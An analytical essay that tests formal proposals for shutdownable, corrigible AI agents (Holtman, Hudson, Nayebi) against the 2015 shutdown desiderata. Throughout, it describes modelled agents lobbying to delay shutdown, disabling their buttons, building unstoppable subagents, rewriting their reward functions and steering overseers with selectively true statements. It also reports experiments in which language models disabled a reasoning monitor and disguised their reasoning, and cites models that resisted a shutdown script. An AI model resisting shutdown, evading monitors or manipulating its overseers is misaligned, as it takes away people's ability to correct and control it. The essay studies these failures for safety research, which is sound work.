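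Carey and Everitt's algorithm requires certainty, as one of several constraints on an agent that otherwise maximizes its utility. None of the four versions meets this standard, and the algorithm's guarantee applies only if some policy does. A less demanding standard could be defined in terms of U_S. Holtman, for example, adds a penalty when the best U_S still attainable falls below a threshold. What the penalty covers depends on what U_S measures. If U_S counts only finished petrol cars, an unstoppable factory for petrol engines does not trigger the penalty.

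Giving Desideratum 4 strict priority avoids the endless checking only if a subagent is either obedient or not, with no degrees in between. Nayebi's definition takes this approach, and the agent pursues its task subject to the condition on subagents. In Nayebi's design, every new agent inherits all the original's values, so the original doesn't weigh an obedient subagent against one that needs fewer resources. The designer gives up the subagents that need fewer resources, including simple special-purpose programs that have no room for such values.

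Strict priority also needs a way to tell whether a subagent will obey, and Nayebi proves that no general method exists. Suppose a checker could determine whether any agent, in any environment, would ever misbehave. If it checked an agent that behaves well while running some program P and misbehaves if P finishes, its verdict would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program. An agent could still build only subagents simple enough to check, and Nayebi shows that checking any agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. But a rule that lets the agent build anything it can't prove disobedient would permit many subagents that might disobey.

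Finally, the designer could add a penalty to U_N for lacking a working stop function. If U_N subtracts 10,000 times the chance that the crane would fail to stop, an exact U_N-maximizer chooses the tested function, and Desiderata 4 and 5 agree. The penalty has to apply whether or not anyone presses the button. If it applied only when someone pressed the button and the crane kept moving, it would have no effect on the 2015 agent, because v_N averages over only the cases without a press.

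This solution is tidy, but it puts the safety requirement in the function that the programmers trust least. If U_N is wrong about subagents, the button can't stop the resulting machines. At the start of their paper, Soares and colleagues also rejected several penalties, including one for building agents without shutdown buttons. The agent would look for help that the penalty's wording doesn't cover, such as the contractor or the irrevocable order.

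Some later work requires less. Thorstad treats the preservation of safety measures as beyond the scope of the shutdown problem. *Towards shutdownable agents*, which reports on training agents to be neutral about when they shut down, doesn't rule out that these agents will create subagents that resist shutdown. It argues that they won't put effort into hiding this, so people will probably notice and can intervene. This standard is much weaker than Desideratum 4 because it relies on people catching each subagent before it becomes hard to stop. It also doesn't cover concealment that takes no effort, since a subagent running among ten thousand routine processes may be hard to find even if nobody tried to hide it.

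## Testing Holtman's claim to meet all five

In the introduction to the 2019 paper, Holtman claims to have constructed agents that satisfy all five desiderata, plus a sixth that the 2015 list lacks. The body of the paper qualifies this claim, which depends on three constraints on the agent's world, on how engineers build the button, and on an expectation about how advanced agents will behave. The kind of support also varies by desideratum.

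| Desideratum | What the 2019 paper offers |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | A formula and a proof, under the three constraints |
| 2 and 3. No incentive to prevent or cause a press | Advice on physical design and an assumption about the normal goal |
| 4. Build only agents that obey shutdown commands | A simulation, a proof about the agent's own reward function, and an expected "emergent incentive" |
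| 5. Otherwise maximize U_N | A formula and a proof, for a modified version of the normal goal |
| 6. Maintain what a minimally successful shutdown will need | A simulation with an added penalty |

### The car factory

The agent runs a factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars or do nothing. It can also build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, they press it after the sixth step. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car is always worth 1.

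Holtman's simulator gives the agent perfect knowledge of this world and computes its best plan exactly. The results therefore show which behavior the reward function favors, without errors from poor training or bad predictions.

With no correction, a press cuts the value of each remaining step from 20 to 10. At the paper's usual lobbying power of 0.6, five lobbying actions lose 10 units but gain 30 by delaying the press three steps. These sums, like those below, ignore the simulator's discount on later rewards. The uncorrected agent lobbied for delay at every power above zero that Holtman tried. Changing the reward for an electric car after the press to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, so a fixed payoff has the same weakness here as c_high has in the 2015 model.

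### A reward function the agent can lose

In the 2015 model, nothing could alter the reward function. Holtman makes it part of the world by dividing each state into two parts: r, the reward function stored in the agent's computer, and x, everything else. The agent acts on whatever r is stored there. If an action would replace r with another function, the agent predicts what its altered self would do and scores the result by the current r, so it has a reason not to rewrite itself carelessly.

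Holtman writes V(r_c, r x) for the total reward, as scored by r_c, that an agent in situation x can expect if it acts on r. Usually r_c and r are the same function, but the distinction matters for Desideratum 4.

The agent's full reward function, R, combines a normal part, R_N, with a shutdown part, R_S. These do the work of U_N and U_S, one time step at a time:

- Before a press, R = R'_N, where R'_N = R_N + g_c.
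- In the step when the agent first sees a press, R = R_S + f_c.
- In every later step, R = R_S.

The correction function is

f_c(x) = V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

The first term of f_c is what the agent would have earned from x onward by keeping its normal goal. The second term subtracts what the agent can earn from R_S. If the press comes after the sixth step, the agent has already earned 6 × 20 = 120. It then earns 19 × 10 = 190 from R_S, and f_c adds 380 − 190 = 190. The total is 500, the same as for 25 steps of petrol production. If lobbying delayed the press to the tenth step, the total would still be 500, minus 2 for each lobbying action. The corrected agent did not lobby at any power Holtman tried in this world.

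The 2015 correction term is calculated from before the button press and averages over cases in which the button is not pressed. Holtman's f_c starts from the situation in which the button has been pressed and conditions on nothing. In this respect it is the many-step counterpart of the function Karl posted in 2014, so it has the same advantage with the coin and the arm and the same weakness on Desideratum 4.

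The other addition, g_c, is a penalty of 10,000 in any step when V(R_S, R_S x) is below a threshold, which Holtman sets at 5. It discourages the agent from entering situations where an agent with the shutdown goal could achieve almost nothing. With g_c, the agent does give up a car to keep its electric production line working.

### The proofs for Desiderata 1 and 5

Holtman restates Desideratum 1 as two formulas and Desideratum 5 as one. Writing π(r x) for the action that an agent with reward function r takes in situation x, they are:

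- D1.1: if somebody has just pressed the button, π(R x) = π(R_S x).
- D1.2: if somebody pressed it earlier, π(R x) = π(R_S x).
- D5: if nobody has pressed it, π(R x) = π(R'_N x).

The proofs work backwards in time. Some time after a press, R is the same as R_S, which gives D1.2. In the step of the press, R also contains f_c, which doesn't depend on the agent's next action, so D1.1 follows in the same way as Theorem 3. The R_S terms then cancel, so a press is worth exactly V(R'_N, R'_N x), the value of continuing with the normal goal. An agent looking ahead to the press therefore plans as an R'_N agent would, which is D5.

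All three proofs need these constraints:

- C1: agents with R, R'_N or R_S always act in a way that leaves their stored reward function unchanged, and nothing else in the world changes it.
- C2: each reward function gives the same score whichever of the three functions the agent has stored.
- C3: the rest of the world behaves the same way whichever of the three functions the agent has stored.

C1 is the demanding one because it assumes that the agent successfully preserves its own reward function, which is a large part of what Desideratum 4 requires of successors. In Holtman's example of how C1 can fail, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars for deleting f_c. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A small offer is enough without the penalty because the timing of a press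 doesn't matter by the agent's own scoring, so it stands to lose only the cars that its altered self will forgo while lobbying. In the simulations, the altered agent violated Desideratum 2 by lobbying to delay the press, though it obeyed the command to switch to electric cars once the press came.

Holtman found a fault by asking what would happen without C3. After a press, the real agent still has R stored in its computer, but the agent imagined in the second term of f_c has R_S. The real agent can therefore build a device that reads the stored function and wrecks electric car production only if it finds R_S. The device never goes off in reality, but in the imagined future it reduces V(R_S, R_S x) from 190 to 0, so the press becomes worth 190 + 380 − 0 = 570 instead of 380. In simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner. Holtman's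 revised correction imagines an agent that has R stored but acts on R_S, so the device would find R there too. The revised proof needs only a version of C1.

### What the agent maximizes before a press

D5 uses R'_N, not R_N, so the proof shows that the agent pursues the normal goal with g_c added. Holtman says that Desideratum 5 allows this exception. The exception is reasonable where g_c prevents an unstoppable subagent, since Desideratum 4 also requires that. It is harder to justify where the agent gives up the car to protect its electric production line, because only Holtman's sixth desideratum requires this.

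The formula also fixes one reading of "otherwise". An R'_N agent can foresee the exact step at which someone will press the button, but it plans as if its goal will stay the same afterwards, not as if nobody will press the button. In one simulation, the agent can stop production for one step to build a petrol line with twice the output. When this chance comes at the sixth step, the agent takes it, but the button press follows immediately, so the new line never makes a car and the true value of R_N falls from 120 to 100.

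Holtman later called this "bureaucratic blindness", comparing the agent to a government office that keeps granting solar subsidies by the old rules until the day the policy changes. Holtman regards it as useful, since an office that ignores coming changes has no reason to fight them. But if Desideratum 5 means maximizing U_N wherever Desiderata 1 to 4 leave a choice, the agent violates it by wasting a step on the investment. Skipping the investment would have produced 10 more petrol cars without causing or preventing a button press.

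### Desiderata 2 and 3 depend on the engineering

Holtman gives no formula for Desiderata 2 and 3. The correction makes the agent indifferent to switching goals, so its behavior depends on the other effects of pressing or disabling the button. To show this, Holtman let the agent press or disable the button at the third step and multiplied that step's car production by a factor.

| Output factor for pressing or disabling | What the agent does |
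|---|---|
| 0.99 | Leaves the button alone |
| 1.00 | Leaves it alone, presses it or disables it, with no preference |
| 1.01 | Presses it or disables it |

A factor of 1.01 means 10.1 cars instead of 10, a gain of 0.2 units. To get that gain, the agent will either permanently disable the button or press it and switch the factory to electric cars for the rest of its life.

Holtman proposes keeping the factor below 1 by building the agent and the button so that tampering uses up substantial resources. The encrypted messages from a remote operations center serve this purpose. R_N could also include a penalty for any object that enters a safety zone around the agent's computer and its receiver, though Holtman admits that the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

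The paper's conclusion about these two desiderata also assumes that R_N contains no explicit incentive related to the button. This doesn't rule out indirect incentives. In the simulation, R_N only counts cars, yet the agent disables the button as soon as that helps production. The designer has to make sure that no way of disabling the button ever increases the agent's reward, including ways the agent discovers years later. For example, if the button's cable contains copper that the factory needs, the factor may already be above 1.

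An agent that disables the button at 1.01 fails Desideratum 2 under the 2015 definition, because it has an incentive to do so. It passes if the requirement is read as a test for an instrumental control incentive, because the extra output would be just as attractive if the button kept working. Holtman's claim is much easier to defend on the second reading, but that reading still allows an agent to disable its button.

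The same difference appears when Holtman simulates the 2015 paper's arm. A single action builds the arm and places a bet. If the agent wins, it makes 20 petrol cars in that step. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button.

| Chance of winning | With the 2015 correction term | With f_c and g_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Bets | Doesn't bet |
| 0.4 | Bets | Doesn't bet |
| 0.5 | Bets | No preference |
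| 0.6 | Bets | Bets |
| 0.7 | Bets | Bets |

Holtman's agent is a clear improvement on the 2015 agent. When the chance of winning is 0.3, the bet is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12 and ordinary production is worth 20, so Holtman's agent refuses the bet, while the 2015 agent accepts it. At 0.6 the bet is worth 24, so Holtman's agent accepts it too. The arm adds nothing to the value of the bet, but the agent has still chosen an action that will press its own button 40% of the time. Holtman counts the agent's behavior at 0.5 and above as a failure, which is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim in the paper's introduction to meet all five requirements.

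### A second assembly line

To test Desideratum 4, Holtman lets the agent build a second assembly line, controlled by a subagent, that makes 10 petrol cars per step. The agent can build a version that stops when it sends a signal or one that never stops, and both take the same resources to build. After the shutdown button is pressed, the unstoppable line loses 20 units per step, as measured by R_S.

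- The uncorrected agent built the stoppable line, because it took those losses into account.
- With f_c alone, the agent had no preference between the two.
- With f_c and g_c, it built the stoppable line, because an unstoppable one would have brought the penalty.
- With 0.9 × f_c instead of f_c, it also built the stoppable line, but it began to lobby for a later press.

The last agent includes R_S in its planning again, at a weight of one tenth, as the fixed mixture from 2014 does with p = 0.1. That weight is enough to make the agent care both whether it can be stopped and when the button is pressed.

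Even the stoppable line doesn't stop at once. The agent sends the stop signal only after the button is pressed, and the signal takes one time step to arrive, so the line makes 10 more unwanted cars.

The penalty works here because the unstoppable line does enough damage to reduce V(R_S, R_S x) below the threshold. A less damaging line might not trigger it. Suppose the main factory can make 10 electric cars per step after a press, and an unstoppable line makes 2 petrol cars per step. The net value under R_S is then 10 − 4 = 6 per step, or 114 over 19 steps, far above the threshold of 5. The agent would incur no penalty, even though people could not stop the petrol line.

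For subagents that neither function covers, such as one that makes only engines, Holtman relies on an "emergent incentive". Advanced agents will usually be unsure which subgoals they will pursue later, so they should prefer subagents they can stop and redirect. Holtman assumes that this will be enough to satisfy Desideratum 4, but welcomes extra safety measures.

The argument plausibly shows that the agent has a reason to keep control for its own purposes, but desideratum 4 is about shutdown commands from people. After someone presses the shutdown button, the main agent acts on R_S, which assigns no value to stopping an engine line. The agent could therefore have a working stop signal for the line and no reason to send it.

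### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who co-wrote *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, thought that Holtman's agent would build successors that resist shutdown. Until someone presses the shutdown button, the agent behaves like an R'_N agent that expects to remain one. A successor that changes its behavior when people press the button will do worse by R'_N than one that ignores them, so the agent should prefer to build a successor that ignores them.

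A reader defending Holtman disagreed, citing the simulation, in which the agent is indifferent with f_c and builds the stoppable line with g_c. The defender argued that the paper relies on the emergent incentive only for subagents that work on subgoals. The defender also invited Wentworth to describe a world in which the agent would build an unstoppable subagent, and offered to program it.

Wentworth proposed a test in which the agent makes only one choice, at the start. It can build a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever, or a machine that does so until people press the button and then makes one electric car per step. The sums below use f_c without g_c and assume that people press the button after six of 25 steps.

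| | Ignores the button | Obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| R_N over the six steps before the press | 12 | 12 |
| R_S over the 19 steps after it | −38 | 19 |
| First part of f_c: add the R_N value of those 19 steps | +38 | +19 |
| Second part of f_c: subtract their R_S value | +38 | −19 |
| Total | 50 | 31 |

Wentworth is right about this case. The agent is not indifferent, because it would give up as much as 19 units to have the machine that ignores the button. This is worse than the result in Theorem 6, where the 2015 agent leaves out a stop function only to save effort.

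The defender is also right about the simulation, because its stoppable line responds to the main agent, not the button. In the future that f_c evaluates, the main agent keeps its normal goal and never sends the stop signal, so both lines keep making petrol cars and score the same. Wentworth's machine responds to the button itself, so it switches to electric cars even in that hypothetical future, where the button press still happens. This agent therefore has less incentive to build a subagent the more directly that subagent obeys people.

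Wentworth also expected the objection to hold with g_c, though less confidently. In this example it probably doesn't. Holtman's threshold of 5 is meant for a larger factory, but with a threshold of 0 the penalty would apply to the disobedient machine at every step and never to the obedient one, so the agent would build the obedient machine. A disobedient machine that left the total above the threshold would still escape the penalty, and the agent would now prefer it.

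Another reader made the opposite complaint, that g_c gives the agent a new incentive to press the button because Holtman did not adjust f_c to match. This seems to be a misreading, because the first term of f_c uses R'_N, which already includes g_c. The agent therefore cannot escape the penalty by causing a press.

### What section 10 proves

Section 10 of Holtman's paper contains a formal proof that the agent has an incentive to preserve R_S. Wentworth had not worked through the notation, but suspected that the proof overlooked the part of f_c that cancels R_S. The proof does include that part, and the cancellation fails for a good reason.

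Suppose that, before the button press, the agent rewrites its R_S as R_S^Δ so that it will go on making petrol cars. After the press, V(R_S, R_S^Δ x) is the value of what the altered agent does. f_c subtracts V(R_S, R_S x), the value of what an unaltered agent would have done in the same situation. These values differ, so the subtraction does not cancel the agent's loss.

A separate assembly line, on the other hand, belongs to x, and x appears in both terms. Whatever damage the line does is present in the real future and in the imagined one, and f_c subtracts it away. With 19 steps left after the press, the values are:

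| What the agent did before the press | Real R_S value | R_N value that f_c adds | R_S value that f_c subtracts | Worth of the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 190 | 380 | 190 | 380 |
| Rewrote its own R_S to favor petrol cars | −380 | 380 | 190 | −190 |
| Built the stoppable second line | 170 | 760 | 170 | 760 |
| Built the unstoppable second line | −190 | 760 | −190 | 760 |

Rewriting R_S lowers the value of the press by 570, but making the second line unstoppable doesn't change it. The correction term therefore cancels losses from a separate subagent but not losses from altering the agent's own reward function. Holtman's simulations are consistent with the finding about the reward function. In them, the agent would raise R_S's reward for a petrol car from −2 to 0.5, which would still leave it making electric cars, but not to 1 or more.

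Section 10 is sound under its constraints, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's objection. The proof covers successors only if they arise by rewriting the function stored in the agent's own computer. Wentworth's agent hands control to a machine outside that computer and then does nothing. Most people would call that machine a successor, but the model treats it as part of x, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

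The proof also assumes that the button might be pressed. If the agent has permanently disabled the button, it no longer has this reason to protect R_S. Meeting the self-modification requirement therefore depends on meeting Desideratum 2, for which the paper offers engineering advice.

Holtman no longer fully supports the 2019 explanation that the 2015 design failed partly because its utility function was fixed. The newer explanation is that Soares and colleagues used a conditional probability where they needed one of Pearl's counterfactuals. This fits the arm well, because Holtman's agent avoids the bad bets that conditioning makes attractive. But it doesn't explain the subagents, since Holtman's f_c contains no conditional probability and the agent is still indifferent to an unstoppable assembly line.

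### Lobbying for other reasons

In the 2020 paper, people can upload a new reward function through the input terminal as often as they like, and the correction term works the same way. Holtman also built a second version of the car factory, in which the corrected agent does sometimes lobby.

In this version, if people see the factory still making petrol cars after they have changed its goal, they conclude that something has broken. About three steps later they attack the factory and disable its petrol equipment. The attack never actually happens, because the agent obeys the update. But the correction term gives the agent what it would have earned by ignoring the update, and in that imagined future the attack takes place. If the agent can't delay the attack, the 19 remaining steps are worth 3 × 20 + 16 × 10 = 220 instead of 380. The update now leaves the agent worse off, so the agent has a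 reason to postpone the update.

| Lobbying power | Does the corrected agent lobby for delay? |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | No |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Yes |
| 1 and above | No |

A weak agent gains too little from lobbying to make it worthwhile. A very powerful one could hold off the attack in the imagined future, so it loses little or nothing from the update. Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears as agents become more powerful. But an agent whose power grows from 0.3 to 1 passes through the range in which it lobbies, and its designers may not know where in that range it is.

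Taylor's three-sided die has the same problem when people resist. Holtman's correction is based on a hypothetical failed update, so it must include assumptions about how people would respond to the failure.

After this finding, Holtman added a warning to the 2019 paper that an agent provably satisfying all six desiderata may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". It would be more accurate to say that the agent satisfies Holtman's formal properties but violates Desideratum 2 as written. An agent that gives up a car to delay the button press has an incentive to prevent the press, at least for a while, and Desideratum 2 makes no exception for other reasons.

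The 2020 paper has a formal property that comes closer to Desiderata 2 and 3 than anything in the 2019 proofs. Under this property, the agent acts identically in two worlds that differ only in what controls the signal from the terminal. Holtman proves that the property holds if the signal affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The lobbying agent has this property. It is indifferent to the digital signal inside its own computer, but not to the people deciding whether to use the terminal, who are part of the rest of the world. The proof therefore supports Desideratum 2 if a button press means the signal, but the second factory is a counterexample if it means the people's decision to use the terminal.

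### Whether to call the agent corrigible

In the 2019 abstract, Holtman claims that a safety layer adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". A critic who had read the first few pages thought this claim far too strong. In the critic's view, Holtman had shown that an agent has a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behavior in some situations, and should have given the property a name readers would not confuse with the ordinary idea of corrigibility.

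Holtman agreed with most of that description and saw nothing wrong with it. The paper uses "corrigible" as shorthand for meeting the six desiderata, a common practice in mathematics, and its abstract limits the proof to "non-hostile universes". Holtman added that the method, like safety engineering in general, reduces risk without eliminating it, and that readers who expected a perfect guarantee were asking for the impossible.

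Holtman's defense would be stronger if all six desiderata had formulas. Holtman can define "corrigible" as any list of properties, but a proof of corrigibility then has to cover the whole list. The 2019 proofs cover Desiderata 1 and 5 and the part of Desideratum 4 that concerns the agent's own reward function. The rest depends on assuming that the engineers will succeed and that a suitable incentive will emerge. "Provably corrigible" is therefore too strong even in Holtman's own technical sense, though "provably indifferent to a change of its own goal" would be fair.

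In later comments, Holtman said that the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved and that the main remaining problem was the policy problem of getting companies to use the methods. When asked about the 2019 result in particular, Holtman said that whether it solves corrigibility depends on what kind of corrigibility people mean and what they count as solved, and that the critics may be right for some meanings. Holtman no longer recommends starting with the 2019 paper and directs readers to later ones, which present the agent as a planner that maximizes utility in a deliberately counterfactual model of the world.

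## Testing later claims

Rubi Hudson and Aran Nayebi each claim that their later design satisfies the 2015 list. Hudson claims to meet four of the five requirements directly and the remaining one through an extension, and Nayebi claims to meet all five. Both reworded the requirements before proving anything about them, so an assessor has to check the new wording as well as the proofs. Max Harms instead proposed replacing the list with a single measure of corrigibility.

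### Hudson's free refusal

The method in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes a goal that a designer already wants to use and turns it into one that accepts updates. An update replaces the agent's goal, and Hudson treats a shutdown as one kind of update. The construction has three steps:

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives while it is acting. Refusing costs nothing.
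2. For each action, the agent predicts how much reward the original goal would yield if it took that action, refused updates, and went on pursuing the original goal.
3. The agent receives that prediction as its reward as soon as it chooses, even if it chose to accept updates. If it did choose to accept, it also receives a small bonus, δ.

The agent optimizes only the reward for its present choice. All the long-term planning is in the prediction, so the agent gains nothing by preserving its goal for the future.

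Suppose again that people shut the warehouse robot down with probability 0.4 if it goes straight to work and 0.1 if it first persuades them not to, and that it packs nothing once it is off. Let δ be 0.5.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 |
| Persuade and refuse | 9 | 9 |
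| Persuade and accept | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 |

As before, the original robot would persuade people if it had to accept. The option to refuse makes persuasion a waste of time, and the bonus then leads the robot to accept instead of refusing. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

### What Hudson proved

Hudson writes that the transformation satisfies Desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5, but the main theorem is about a narrower property. Under it, a goal is corrigible if the best actions would stay the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through "designated channels". This fits Desiderata 2 and 3 fairly well if they are read as asking whether the agent would gain from changing only the chance of a press. The transformed robot wouldn't, since its reward is calculated as if it refuses anyway.

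However, the definition doesn't require obedience. An agent with a bonus for refusing every update would also satisfy it, because guaranteeing the survival of its goal would change nothing. Desideratum 1 depends on the bonus for accepting updates. The second half of the theorem covers this desideratum by showing that the agent's best policy always accepts. A separate result shows that the agent will let people interrupt an action partway through, which matters if the action is dangerous.

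The proof has two main conditions. The original goal must not include a preference about which goal the agent has, and an action must have the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has when taking it. The second condition resembles Holtman's constraint C3.

"Designated" also narrows what counts as a press. In one of Hudson's experiments, the agent is meant to accept shutdown from one source and disable another. That is sensible if the other source is an intruder. But if a designer designates the red button and forgets the main power switch, the theorem allows the agent to disable the power switch.

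Interference remains a problem when the agent loses nothing by it, as it did for the 2015 function. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the transformation doesn't discourage such interference, and asks designers to ensure that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel. Like Holtman's agent, the robot would also disable the button if that increased its output.

For Desideratum 5, Hudson proves that the transformed agent pursues the original goal as well as the original agent does, until the first request for an update. No other corrigible goal serves the original goal better if that goal is sure to survive. In this sense, the transformation does not reduce performance. Thorstad, by contrast, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have imposed a "high safety tax" on performance.

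A loss remains when the agent can foresee a press, because the agent has the same "bureaucratic blindness" as Holtman's. If people are certain to press the button at noon, the robot will still start an all-day job instead of a smaller one it could finish by eleven.

### Why Desideratum 4 needs an extension

Without the extension, the robot would prefer the unstoppable crane from the earlier example, which scores 10, to the stoppable one, which scores 6. Refusing its own updates doesn't help the robot here, because the stoppable crane would still stop.

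Hudson therefore also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of everything it builds. In the imagined case where it refuses, both cranes are worth 10. Hudson then subtracts a penalty for any action that creates an agent without the recursive form of corrigibility. The penalty is larger than the whole range of values the original goal can assign, so no amount of extra work can make up for it.

The theorem assumes that the designer has a complete list of these actions. Hudson says defining them is beyond the scope of the work and suggests using, as a short-term approximation, the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list wouldn't cover the crane's control software. The proof shows that the agent avoids whatever is on the list, so it establishes a ban in the terms used for Desideratum 4, but most of the difficulty lies in writing the list.

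### An intervention on the agent's own answer

In Hudson's method, the agent imagines carrying on regardless while people press the button as often as they really would. This is an intervention on the agent's own choice between accepting and refusing shutdown. The method doesn't condition on "no press" or suppose that something keeps the button from being pressed.

Such an agent gains nothing by building an arm that presses the button on tails. It imagines ignoring the press and getting 0 for tails, so building the arm and watching are both worth 5. It also turns down a rigged bet that pays only if nobody presses, because people still press in the imagined case. But it takes a bet that pays only if it is still running in the evening, because it imagines refusing the shutdown and winning. It then accepts the real shutdown and loses the bet.

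A harder case arises when people would destroy a robot that refused to stop. Refusing then carries a penalty, which violates an assumption of the method, and the transformed robot again persuades people not to press the button. Holtman's second car factory and Taylor's three-sided die have the same weakness.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds and on three language models. The figures below are from the revision of August 2026.

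In the first grid world, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a target worth 32. Each tile sent a shutdown signal with a probability of 90%. One was a designated channel and the other was not, and the agent could press a button to disable either. Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times. With both tiles active at the start, the results were:

| Version | Accepted shutdown through the designated channel | Disabled the designated channel |
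|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.25% | 10.94% |
| Extra reward of 128 for accepting a shutdown | 9.38% | 10.94% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 62.50% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.06% | 3.12% |

The third row illustrates Desideratum 2 well, because agents that couldn't refuse the signal mostly learned to stop it from coming. The second row is weaker evidence, because its low score probably reflects too little training. An agent that had fully learned its incentives would shut down for a reward of 128 rather than reach the target for 32. The experiment also began by training every version on examples of refusal. The transformation gives its bonus for the choice itself, even when no signal comes, which is probably easier to learn.

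In the second grid world, the agent collected fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update about 98% of the time, compared with 5% under standard training. The agent without an option to refuse avoided supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 per run, compared with 1.09 for the transformed agent. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, with 96% acceptance. Where fruit was scarce, acceptance was 74% with the reward and 95% with the transformation.

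In the third experiment, Hudson gave language models 64 coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down before their code ran if it caught them cheating. When the prompt told the models to avoid being caught and let them disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4% of tasks on average. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%, though nearly all of those attempts came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

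The last result is weak evidence about the transformation, because the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that was just following instructions would produce the same numbers. Plain instructions can have a large effect in such tests. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted a shutdown script between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Hudson's experiment did not compare the new prompt with an ordinary instruction to leave the monitor alone.

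### Nayebi's version of the list

Nayebi presents the five desiderata as a paraphrase, but every item changes.

| 2015 requirement | Nayebi's paraphrase | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. U must incentivize shutdown after a press | The agent "willingly shuts down" | A comparison of expected values becomes a description of the agent's attitude |
| 2. U must not incentivize preventing a press | The agent must not stop people from pressing | The heading still mentions incentives, but the sentence concerns conduct, so an agent that tries and fails would pass |
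| 3. U must not incentivize causing a press | The agent must not "seek" to press its button or cause a press | The test becomes one of what the agent is trying to do |
| 4. U must incentivize building other agents only insofar as they obey | Any subagent or successor must respect shutdown commands | A condition on incentives becomes a requirement on results |
| 5. Otherwise, maximize U_N | "In the absence of shutdown", maximize the "intended" U_N | "Otherwise" gets one reading, and a possibly flawed first attempt becomes the intended function |

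Nothing in the mathematics corresponds to "willingly". The last change matters more, because the button exists to protect people from a U_N they did not intend.

The agent plays a version of the off-switch game, in which it can do one of three things: act at once and disable the switch, propose an action and wait for a person to answer "on" or "off", or switch itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts, which Nayebi calls heads:

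1. Deference is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access is 0, minus any change in the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is 0, minus the average change in a set of other measures that the designer chooses, again compared with doing nothing.
5. Task reward is the ordinary goal, kept between −B and B.

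The weights, α_1 to α_5, fall in that order, with gaps large enough to make the earlier heads dominate. If c is the smallest penalty that the caution head can register, the conditions are:

α_1 > α_3 + α_4/2 + B·α_5

α_3 > α_4/2 + B·α_5

α_4 > (2B/c)·α_5

With B at 10 and c at 0.1, the weights 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 satisfy them. Acting without approval loses 680 on deference. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can add at most 440 + 210 + 20 = 670, so the agent always waits for approval.

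### What Nayebi's first theorem establishes

Nayebi proves that every best policy in the one-round game waits, tells the truth, and causes none of the avoidable side effects that the caution head measures. Nayebi counts this as satisfying Desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5.

For Desideratum 1, the theorem proves that the agent asks permission. Whether it then stops depends on the switch. If the switch is already broken, the agent waits, the person answers "off", and the agent keeps running, yet it has followed the best policy. In Nayebi's 2025 version, the formula for a working switch missed this case because it treated whatever follows an "off" answer as an "off" state, so every switch counted as working. The 2026 paper fixed this by giving the agent a separate on/off flag.

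The proof for Desideratum 2 assumes that waiting never affects the switch, so its sum of 670 leaves out the switch-access head. Waiting itself does not affect the switch, but the person may then approve an action that blocks it as a side effect. For example, the robot could get permission to store boxes in the corridor. Including the switch-access head's 230 would raise the sum to 900, more than the 680 the agent loses by acting at once, and the proof would fail.

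Truthfulness is meant to support Desideratum 3 by removing false reasons to press the button, but true statements can also steer people. Once the first four heads are satisfied, the agent chooses the permitted message with the highest expected task reward, based on the person's real chance of answering "on" or "off". Suppose an approved job is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 0. The robot can truthfully report either that it serviced its brake in March or that the brake has a crack. The person approves the job 90% of the time after the first message and 10% of the time after the second. The expected rewards are therefore 9 and 1, so the robot reports the service.

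Nayebi replies that the caution head blocks statements that are true but lead people toward irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on which measures the designer chooses. One suggested measure is whether a shutdown is still possible, and talking about the service record doesn't change that. A measure of how likely people are to choose shutdown would catch the omission, but it would also penalize the robot for reporting the crack, since the report changes that likelihood too.

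In the proof, "otherwise" therefore means maximizing the task reward at the true probability of a press, with the other heads taking priority. Under that reading alone, the warehouse robot persuades its programmers. Nayebi relies on the higher-priority heads to stop this, but they still allow selective honesty.

The agent in the 2015 paper carried on until somebody pressed a button, but this one needs an answer before every action. A robot that takes 500 actions a day would therefore need 500 answers.

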